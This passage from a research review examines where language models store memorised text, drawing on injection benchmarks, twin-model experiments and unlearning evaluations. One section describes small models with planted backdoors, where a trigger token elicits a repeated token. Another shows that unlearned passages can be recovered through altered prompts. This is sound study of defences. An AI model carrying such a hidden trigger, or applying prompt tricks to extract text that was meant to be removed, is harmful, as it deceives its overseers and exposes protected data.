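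INJ does not vary rarity either, but it chooses neurons at random, so the true location cannot depend on the type of text. Suppose researchers inject the same sentence about the Gamma variant into different neurons in two copies of a model. Both copies can recite the sentence, and its tokens are the same, so rarity, text type and (very nearly) predictability are equal. Any wrong picks that a method makes in both copies must come from how the model processes the sentence, not from where it is stored.

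Chang and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 124M experiment with new random neurons for every sentence, so they already had suitable models for this. They compared only the recall, which hardly changed. A fairly easy way to measure how far rarity misleads each method would be to compare the neurons it wrongly picked across the runs and check whether they overlap more for sentences with rarer tokens.

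### Planted errors in small models

Another kind of benchmark plants known text in a model, but the text's location in the model is unknown. In *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) built TinyMem, a set of small GPT-2-style models with 0.4 to 9.6 million parameters. They trained some of the models on number sequences and others on Wikipedia text.

In one version, the researchers planted random errors, which they call noise. For example, a sequence that counts up in twos might run 8, 10, 11, 14. A model that had only learned the rule would continue with 12 after 10, so a model that produces 11 must have memorised that sequence. This clearly distinguishes recall from prediction, which is difficult with a text like the baseball notice. In another version, they planted backdoors, in which a trigger is followed by a single token repeated for the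 rest of the sequence.

Sakarvadia and colleagues compared 17 ways of preventing or removing this memorisation. Eleven of them first locate neurons or weights and then remove them, including the five methods from Chang and colleagues. The best overall was a new method called BalancedSubnet, which learns which individual weights to remove by minimising

$$-(1-w)\,\mathrm{NLL}(\text{memorised}) + w\,\mathrm{NLL}(\text{control})$$

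Here *w* sets how much the control text counts. The method searches for weights whose removal lowers the probability of the memorised text but not of the controls. A simpler version, Subnet, has no control term, so comparing the two shows roughly what the controls contribute.

| Model and memorised text | Measure | Before | Subnet | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number model, noise | Recited | 34.7% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
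| | Accuracy on normal sequences | 97.0% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Number model, backdoor | Recited | 99.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| | Accuracy on normal sequences | 97.0% | 61.6% | 96.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B, ordinary memorised text | Recited | 89.3% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| | Perplexity on other text | 19.5 | 29.4 | 22.7 |

For Pythia 6.9B, the researchers used the memorised sequences that Chang and colleagues had released, and searched for a single set of weights to remove for all of them. In all three cases, Subnet stopped nearly all the recitation but did considerably more damage to performance on other text. A method can evidently stop recitation while selecting many weights that are not specific to memorisation.

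BalancedSubnet uses random non-memorised sequences as controls, so it protects only the weights needed for ordinary text. In the noise experiments, only the memorised sequences contain planted errors. The selected weights could therefore include some that process out-of-place tokens in any text.

TinyMem itself could supply better controls. For the Wikipedia models, Sakarvadia and colleagues planted errors in 1,000 passages and split them into four groups, whose passages each appeared 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times in the training data. The four-layer model recited only 13% of the passages. The unrecited passages come from the same source and contain the same kind of errors, and some may have been duplicated as often as recited ones. If BalancedSubnet used them as controls, the weights it selected would be much more likely to be specific to recitation.

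The backdoor results are a reason not to dismiss every component that responds to particular tokens. In the Wikipedia models, the trigger is a single token, and whatever detects it is part of the cause of the planted behaviour. All five methods from Chang and colleagues failed on this task, and the four-layer model still produced the backdoor text every time. BalancedSubnet removed it completely, but perplexity rose from 63.2 to 71.9. However, a backdoor is closer to a rule than to a memorised passage, because the model also applies it to sequences outside its training data.

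### Removing memorised text that nobody selected

BalancedSubnet needs examples of the text to remove. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, instead looked for directions in the weights that matter little on average, which requires no such examples. They reasoned that a direction the model uses to recite one passage will hardly matter for the rest of the corpus.

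They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and split each feed-forward weight matrix into many small pieces. Each piece reads from one direction $v_j$ in the input and writes to one direction $u_i$ in the output. Its score is

$$\Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average squared activation along the input direction and $\lambda_i$ is the average squared gradient along the output direction. The product estimates the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the average loss rises when the weights move in that direction. The edit keeps the pieces with the highest scores and removes the rest.

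The researchers report that this edit suppressed the target texts about as well as BalancedSubnet, removed far more of the memorised texts that neither method had targeted, and left the model with a lower perplexity. This helps anyone who wants to reduce recitation in general, but it is ambiguous evidence about location. The curvature edit seems to affect something that many recitations share, while BalancedSubnet's weights seem to be more specific to the texts it targets. Merullo and colleagues think that memorisation is hard to pinpoint and is probably spread widely through the model.

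Rarity could again be part of the explanation, because averaging over the corpus gives low scores to directions that are seldom active. Suppose one input direction has an activation of 1 at every token, and another has an activation of 10 at only one token in 10,000. Their average squared activations are 1 and 0.01. The edit would therefore tend to remove the second direction whether it belongs to a memorised passage or to an uncommon surname.

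The edit's side effects are consistent with this. The model became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but not at logical reasoning or at answering questions from a text in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues attribute these side effects to narrowly used directions in the weights, a broader explanation that could include rare tokens. Measuring the loss on rare tokens in non-memorised text before and after the edit would show how much of the effect comes from them.

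### Known locations in larger models

*LACUNA* (2026) is the most direct successor to INJ. It inserted the personal details of 1,200 invented people, including email addresses, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, into OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. It divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. A passage about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text in the same training run could change any weight.

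This design improves on INJ in several ways. The model keeps learning ordinary language as it memorises the details, which is closer to real pretraining than training on one sentence until the loss is almost zero. The locations are individual weights, including attention weights, instead of whole neurons. Models of both sizes also scored roughly the same on general benchmarks before and after the insertion.

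The developers used LACUNA to evaluate unlearning methods, which had to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three. The existing methods did well when judged by the model's answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the details. When the developers restricted a simple gradient method to the correct weights, it erased the details much more thoroughly. Knowing where details are stored therefore helps to remove them, although successful editing is weak evidence that one has found the location.

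The groups to be kept are also better controls than most in this literature. Their details come from the same collection of invented people, and the model memorised them in the same training run but in other weights. A method that looked for weights involved in recalling personal details would select the weights for both sets. The match is imperfect because the questions about the two sets concern different kinds of detail, and a licence number is much less predictable than an email address built from a person's name. LACUNA tests whether the model can answer questions about a person, not whether it can continue a passage word for word.

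Random locations make INJ and LACUNA good tests of localisation methods, but ordinary training does not spread a text over a random set of weights. A method that finds the randomly chosen weights in these benchmarks could still be wrong about where the baseball notice is stored if natural memorisation relies on components that the model also uses for other text.

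## Experiments that inject text and train a twin model without it

INJ and *LACUNA* confine a text to weights that researchers chose at random. Another design does not restrict where the text is stored. Researchers insert a new text into the training data of one model, and train a twin from the same checkpoint on the same data without that text.

### What a twin holds constant

Let $A(x;\theta)$ be a component's attribution score on text *x* in a model with weights $\theta$. The comparison is then

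$$\Delta_{\text{twin}}(x) = A(x;\theta_{\text{with}}) - A(x;\theta_{\text{without}})$$

Both models are tested on the same text, so token rarity, length, format and domain are identical. This is a tighter control than any matched text, because researchers can match only the properties they think of.

Comparing the twin models still mixes familiarity with recitation, because only one model has seen the text. Separating the two would require other injected texts that the model saw equally often but cannot recite. The model trained on the text will also usually predict it more confidently. A component that responds to confidence, such as the token-frequency neurons of Stolfo and colleagues, can therefore behave differently in the two models even if its weights are the same.

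Training on a text full of surnames might mostly change the weights that process rare words. Comparing the model with its twin would correctly show that those weights changed, but the result might not hold for a text made of common words. Researchers could check this by injecting both kinds of text and comparing the results.

### A hundred new texts in Pythia

Huang and colleagues built twins from saved checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They collected 100 texts of 256 tokens, all published after the end of 2020, when the Pile's data stops. The texts came from Wikipedia, BBC News, academic papers, quotations from novels and code in three new programming languages. They used two searchable indexes of the Pile to confirm that no text shared more than 50 consecutive characters with it.

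Each injected text replaced one training example at regular intervals, starting at a random point. The twin trained on the original examples in the same order. Both models started with the same optimiser state, which Huang and colleagues reconstructed by first training on a million examples.

They inserted each text once in every 10,000 or every 50,000 examples, rates based on the frequencies at which the 160-million-parameter model memorises some sequences from the Pile and not others. The examples in these runs had 256 tokens, but those used to count natural frequencies had 2,048, so the injected texts recurred about eight times as often per token of training data as the natural sequences.

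Their measure also gives high scores more easily than the usual test. They prompted the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from the text, let it generate 64 tokens, and recorded the longest exact match from the start of any continuation. A text of 256 tokens provides several hundred prompts, and only one of them has to produce a long match for the text to score high.

Even by this measure, models memorised little from a single exposure. When Huang and colleagues put a text into one batch of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model later reproduced at most about 12 tokens of it on average. Larger batches led to shorter matches, and Pythia was originally trained with batches of 1,024 examples. Huang and colleagues conclude that smaller Pythia models are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary text from one exposure.

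This casts doubt on memorised sequences that seem to have only one or two copies. For the examples that Huang and colleagues print, a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the sequence could already produce it or a close variant. One example is a list of font files with ascending numbers in their names (batang12, batang14, batang16). An earlier checkpoint therefore works as a rough twin that needs no extra training. If it can already produce the text, the later exposure cannot be the reason. Besides the variants and templates described earlier, 17% of the rare sequences they examined were repeating or counting patterns, and 8% combined common phrases by a rule given in the prompt.

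Memorisation also depended on how good the model already was at predicting text. With the same texts and number of exposures, later checkpoints memorised longer stretches. The 2.8-billion-parameter model memorised more after 20 exposures than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40.

### Shuffled copies and the rare-word key

The shuffled copies of the 100 texts test the idea that rare words work as a key for looking up a stored passage. Shuffling doesn't change a text's average token rarity, but it makes the order almost unpredictable. The "bag of rare words" in Stoehr and colleagues' conjecture ignores order, so if finding a distinctive key were the main difficulty in recall, the models should have memorised the shuffled copies at least as well as the originals.

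They mostly did worse. At an injection rate of one in 50,000, the originals had longer memorised stretches on average at every checkpoint except one. At one in 10,000 the gap was narrower, especially for the smaller model. The exception was the 2.8-billion-parameter model at step 10,000, where the originals had no advantage at either rate. Huang and colleagues do not explain it, but it may be due to chance, since each run contained only 4 to 10 injected texts.

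Because each pair has the same tokens, differences in token rarity cannot explain why the models memorised the originals better. The more likely reason is that ordinary text is easier to predict. Huang and colleagues conclude that recall involves more than finding a sequence by a unique identifier.

This rules out the strong version of the rare-word idea, but not a weaker one. Shuffling leaves the key about as distinctive as before but makes the continuation much harder to store, because grammar and topic no longer help the model predict any of it. The perplexity of memorised shuffled texts fell faster during training than that of the originals. The models may therefore have learned more about the shuffled texts and still recited less of them, much as rare sequences in *Memory Dial* gained more from training but ended with higher loss.

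Huang and colleagues shuffled whole texts, so their results do not separate the difficulty of finding a passage from the difficulty of storing it. Shuffling only the prefix or only the continuation would be more informative. If the prefix works as an unordered bag of rare words, a text with only its prefix shuffled should be about as easy to memorise as the original. A text with only its continuation shuffled should be much harder.

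### Which recalled tokens depend on the prefix

If a prefix retrieves a whole stored passage, every token of the passage should depend on the model's internal state at the prefix. Huang and colleagues tested this on 50 injected sequences, both original and shuffled, in models trained from the 160-million-parameter checkpoint at step 80,000. They overwrote the residual stream at one prefix position and one layer with the values from a random Pile text, and checked whether the model still produced the next memorised token.

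Let $p_l$ be the share of replacements at location *l* after which it did. The dependence of the *t*-th recalled token on the prefix is then

$$d_t = 1 - \min_{l}\, p_l$$

where the minimum runs over all prefix positions and layers. If the most damaging location leaves the token intact in 30% of runs, the dependence is 0.7. If no single replacement ever changes the token, it is zero. (The paper prints a maximum in place of the minimum, but that contradicts its statement that the first recalled token always scores 1.)

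The share of tokens that depended on the prefix fell as the recitation went on. The remaining dependences often followed grammar. For example, a direct object depended on the verb before it, and a closing bracket depended on the opening one. Huang and colleagues infer that the model may memorise only some of the tokens and fill in the rest by ordinary prediction.

But a token can be independent of the prefix and still be memorised. When predicting the twentieth token, the model can also use the previous 19 tokens of the passage, which the experiment did not change. It may have stored the passage so that each part helps it predict the next. Replacing one position at a time also misses any information that the model holds at several positions at once.

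Relatively rare prefix tokens mattered more in sequences without clear structure, which supports the view that rare words help to retrieve a passage. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that transformers also attend to rare tokens in sequences they have never seen. They patched only models that had memorised the texts. Repeating the experiment on the twin, with the twin's own most probable next token as the outcome, would show whether memorisation makes the rare tokens more important than they already were.

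If a second-layer head like the one in GPT-Neo had collected everything the model needs from the rare words, overwriting those positions in later layers should make no difference. But Huang and colleagues found that most memorised tokens depended on states from the middle layers. In the 12-layer model, a token that depended on the prefix still had about one such dependence at layer 4 on average. So, at least in Pythia, an early head cannot be the only route from the prefix to the recited text.

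They also tried altered versions of the first Harry Potter sentence on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. It still recited that the family was "perfectly normal, thank you very much" when they changed the surname from Dursley to Slytherin and the house number from four to twenty-one, and also when they changed Privet Drive to Oak Street. But when they kept both rare names and changed only "proud to say" to "glad to say", it produced a different sentence.

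In these examples, the surname Dursley was not necessary for recall, and having all the rare names was not sufficient. This fits poorly with the idea that a literal bag of rare words triggers recall. However, the examples are few, the sentence is famous enough to have many variants online, and Slytherin is also a distinctive name from the same books. Huang and colleagues report more generally that substitutes with a related meaning were more likely to preserve the recitation than random ones. They describe the trigger as a set of abstract states spread over several tokens.

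### Swapping states between the twins

The most direct evidence about location comes from copying internal values from the model that memorised the texts into its twin. This is possible because the twins share a checkpoint and nearly all their later data. Two models with separate training histories would usually represent text too differently for copying to work.

Huang and colleagues analysed 2,000 recalled tokens from 120 memorised sequences, using 160-million-parameter models and an injection rate of one in 10,000. The twin model, trained without these sequences, predicted about 25% of the tokens correctly. Some of the sequences were shuffled, and ordinary prediction should rarely succeed on those, so the share for natural text alone is probably higher.

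That quarter matters for ablation studies. In a typical 32-token recitation, ordinary prediction would supply about eight tokens. Removing a component that the model needs only for ordinary text could make one of those eight wrong. The sequence would then fail the exact-match test even though the model still contained all the information specific to that sequence.

Huang and colleagues set those tokens aside and asked whether the others required changed weights. For the feed-forward block in layer *i*, they ran the same prefix through both models and copied values into the twin in three ways:

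- *None*: the twin receives the surrounding attention output and residual stream, but its feed-forward block still processes the twin's own input.
- *In*: the twin's feed-forward block also receives the input from the model that memorised the text, and processes it with the twin's own weights.
- *Out*: the twin receives the finished output of the other model's feed-forward block.

For each of these they calculated *p*, the share of cases in which the twin then produced the memorised token. The reuse score is

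$$R_i = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose the three shares are 20%, 50% and 70%. Copying the finished output raises the share from 20% to 70%, and copying only the input raises it to 50%, so the score is 30/50, or 0.6. This means the twin's ordinary weights can reproduce 60% of the block's effect. A score near zero would mean the effect depends on something stored in that block during training. The same calculation applies to attention.

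Comparing activations in the two models could not establish this alone. Once an early layer has changed, every later layer receives different input and produces different activations, even if its weights are the same. Giving both versions of a block the same input separates a change in the block from a change in earlier layers.

Most feed-forward and attention layers had scores above 50%, so the model recalled text largely with computations it had already learned from other text. Scores were only about 30% for the feed-forward blocks in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4 (of 12 layers, numbered from zero). Huang and colleagues think these parts probably store memorised information.

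This is better evidence for the lower layers than comparisons in pretrained models, because a difference in rarity, format or domain cannot produce it. Stoehr and colleagues also found their head in layer 1 of GPT-Neo, but the attention score here covers all the heads in the layer together and does not show which tokens they attend to. Even in these layers, ordinary weights accounted for nearly a third of the effect, so Huang and colleagues consider it difficult to isolate the stored information fully, even for a single token.

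Copying also transferred only a little of a passage. When Huang and colleagues copied the residual stream of the last layer, the twin produced the next memorised token in 85% of cases, which confirms that the two models' states are compatible. The success rate for four tokens in a row was almost zero. They take this as a sign that the information is spread across tokens. Another possibility is that the copied state determines only the next token or two, and the twin then has to continue with weights that were never trained on the passage.

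In the frozen-attention experiment described earlier, the model could still memorise long stretches of text with every attention weight frozen, although attention in layers 1 and 4 seems to change specifically when all weights are trainable. Comparing a model with its twin can therefore show where training stored something, but not that it had to be stored there. Freezing the attention weights also does not freeze the attention *pattern*. A head computes its attention from the residual stream, which the trainable feed-forward blocks below it can change, so the head may attend to different tokens of the injected text after training even though its own weights are unchanged.

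The conclusion that feed-forward layers are necessary also rests on a somewhat uneven comparison. Feed-forward layers hold 35% of the model's weights and attention heads hold 17%, so the model had about half as many weights to store the text in when only attention was trainable.

### Recall after unlearning

Stoehr and colleagues' fine-tuning did not show whether GPT-Neo 125M had lost a passage or only one way of producing it. Huang and colleagues tested this on the same model with 50-token prompts and continuations. They compared three methods. The first, gradient ascent, trains the model to raise its loss on the memorised text. The second does the same but updates only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. The third, a pruning method from Chang and colleagues, removes 0.1% of the neurons.

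After unlearning, they prompted the model with about 1,000 altered versions of each original prompt. Some versions were shorter, some included up to 20 more tokens of the passage, and others replaced a word or number with a similar one. For each passage, they recorded the longest exact match that any altered prompt produced.

| Method | Original prompt | Longer or shorter prompts | Reworded prompts |
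|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 tokens | 35 | 31 |
| Fine-tuning 0.1% of weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Removing 0.1% of neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the two fine-tuning methods, the share of passages that the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% with the original prompts to 56% with the altered ones. One passage was a California court notice about unpublished opinions. With the original prompt, the unlearned model's output diverged from the notice at a rule number. When the prompt was extended to the middle of that number, the model reproduced the rest correctly. It also reproduced the whole notice when the opening "NOT TO BE" was changed to "stay".

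Pruning was more robust, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text on the altered prompts. A low match can then occur because the model no longer writes properly, so it is weak evidence that the model has lost the passage.

The comparison favours the altered prompts, because the best of 1,000 attempts will beat a single attempt even if the alterations do nothing useful. A twin that never saw the passage would provide the missing baseline. Its output on the same prompts would show how long a match to expect from ordinary prediction, especially when the prompt includes part of the answer. Still, ordinary prediction is unlikely to account for 50 exact tokens of a passage that the model had apparently stopped reciting.

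The stress tests show that suppressing a recitation does not remove the text, so the fine-tuning results are poor evidence that the high-gradient weights contained it. But the tests don't show that those were the wrong weights, because the passages were just as recoverable after training all the weights, which must include the right ones. The passages more likely remained recoverable because both methods trained against only one prompt for each.

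### Random insertion during full pretraining

Huang and colleagues added their texts in short training runs that continued from saved checkpoints. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) instead trained pairs of models from scratch in *HUBBLE*, using models with one or eight billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion training tokens. Each pair has a standard model and a "perturbed" one, whose training data also contains inserted book passages, encyclopaedia extracts, invented biographies, chats and test questions. All the models, data and intermediate checkpoints are public.

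Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Passages with different copy counts therefore have the same rarity, format and predictability on average, which is almost never true of naturally repeated text. They also removed 7,540 existing documents that matched the insertions, to keep the copy counts accurate. They placed each text between ordinary documents and never split it across two training sequences. With all copies included, the insertions make up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one.

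The standard model can show any imbalance left by the random draw. The table gives AUCs for separating inserted passages from those with zero copies by the model's loss. The passages come from little-read Project Gutenberg books, and the models have eight billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
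| Perturbed | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Standard | 0.522 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.540 | 0.545 |

The standard model was trained on none of these passages, so its scores differ from 0.5 because of chance differences between the groups. A single copy moved the perturbed model's score only about 0.02 beyond the standard model's. With 64 or more copies, the perturbed model's scores separated the groups almost perfectly.

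The suite also includes one-billion-parameter models trained with the insertions at different stages. The final model had not memorised the inserted texts when all the copies came in the first quarter of training, but when they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than the regular perturbed model did. The same number of copies also had less effect in a larger training set. A model can therefore memorise two texts to very different degrees even if they have the same duplication count. Studies of pretrained models that match texts on duplication would benefit from also matching them on when the copies appeared, which is possible for Pythia because the order of its training data is public.

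Wei and colleagues suggest using the insertions to test whether knowledge sits in particular parameters, but they did not do so themselves. A search in October 2026 found no localisation study that uses these models. Such a study could score every head on passages with 256 copies and passages with none, in both models of a pair:

$$\mathrm{DiD} = \big[\bar A_{256} - \bar A_{0}\big]_{\text{perturbed}} - \big[\bar A_{256} - \bar A_{0}\big]_{\text{standard}}$$

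Here $\bar A$ is a head's average attribution score on a group of passages, and the result is called a difference in differences. The first bracket removes general differences between the two models, which affect both groups of passages. The second removes chance differences between the groups. A head that only favours rare tokens would score about zero. Selecting only the memorised passages could reintroduce a difference in rarity, but researchers can skip this step if the model recites nearly every passage with 256 copies.

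Wei and colleagues' unlearning tests come closest to this. They tried to remove half of the passages and biographies with 256 copies while keeping the other half. All three methods failed, and all damaged the half they were meant to keep. The halves were assigned at random, so they do not differ systematically in rarity, source or exposure. A method that finds only components for frequently repeated passages, or for this kind of text, would fail in this way.

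*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied a difference in differences to randomly chosen mathematics problems. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on some of the problems and compared it with the model before fine-tuning. At each layer, they measured how well a simple classifier and the model's output matrix could each predict the solution's next token from the residual stream. With more passes over the training problems, both sets of predictions improved more for those problems than for the others. Activation patching placed the effect in the intermediate layers, somewhat higher than the changed parts in Huang and colleagues' twins. However, the model was over 40 times larger than those twins, and the researchers measured how predictable the solutions were without requiring the model to recite them.

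### Randomly relabelled examples

Researchers have also used randomness to study a simpler kind of memorisation, in which a model learns a wrong label for a text. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) fine-tuned four 12-layer language models, including GPT-Neo 125M, on 12 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They gave wrong labels to a random 15% of the training examples. A model can learn a wrong label only by memorising the example, and because the examples were chosen at random, their words are on average no rarer than those in the other examples.

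They also trained a twin on the original labels, with the same random seeds. They replaced some of the first model's layers with the twin's and counted how many wrong labels the first model forgot. For most combinations of model and task, replacing any single layer undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks that they describe in detail, undoing it completely required replacing 7 to 10 layers.

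Early layers mattered more overall, but the better a model generalised to new examples of a task, the more its memorisation involved later layers. In a 24-layer model, the middle layers mattered more than the last ones.

Dankers and Titov explain why early layers matter without assuming that they store the labels. Within the network, a relabelled example starts close to examples of its true class and gradually moves towards the wrong one. Replacing early layers stops this movement before it has gone far, while replacing late layers often happens too late to stop it. Early layers could therefore look crucial in an ablation even if every layer contributed to the memorisation.

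They also tested their methods on models in which only two chosen layers could learn the wrong labels. Replacing layers identified the chosen ones almost every time. The layer with the largest gradients was one of the two in just over 60% of cases, and for Pythia, gradients were barely better than guessing. This is another reason to be cautious about evidence from gradients alone, although the test favoured layer replacement because it confined learning to whole layers.

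Dankers and Titov report that Maini and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for image classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. In those classifiers, memorisation involved small sets of neurons throughout the network and was not confined to any particular layer.

These results may not carry over to verbatim text. A wrong label is one choice among two to eight options, whereas the baseball notice requires 50 correct tokens in a row. Relabelled examples also differ from the rest, even when chosen at random, because their labels contradict their content. Some of the layers involved may be overriding a correct classification, which reciting a trademark notice does not require.
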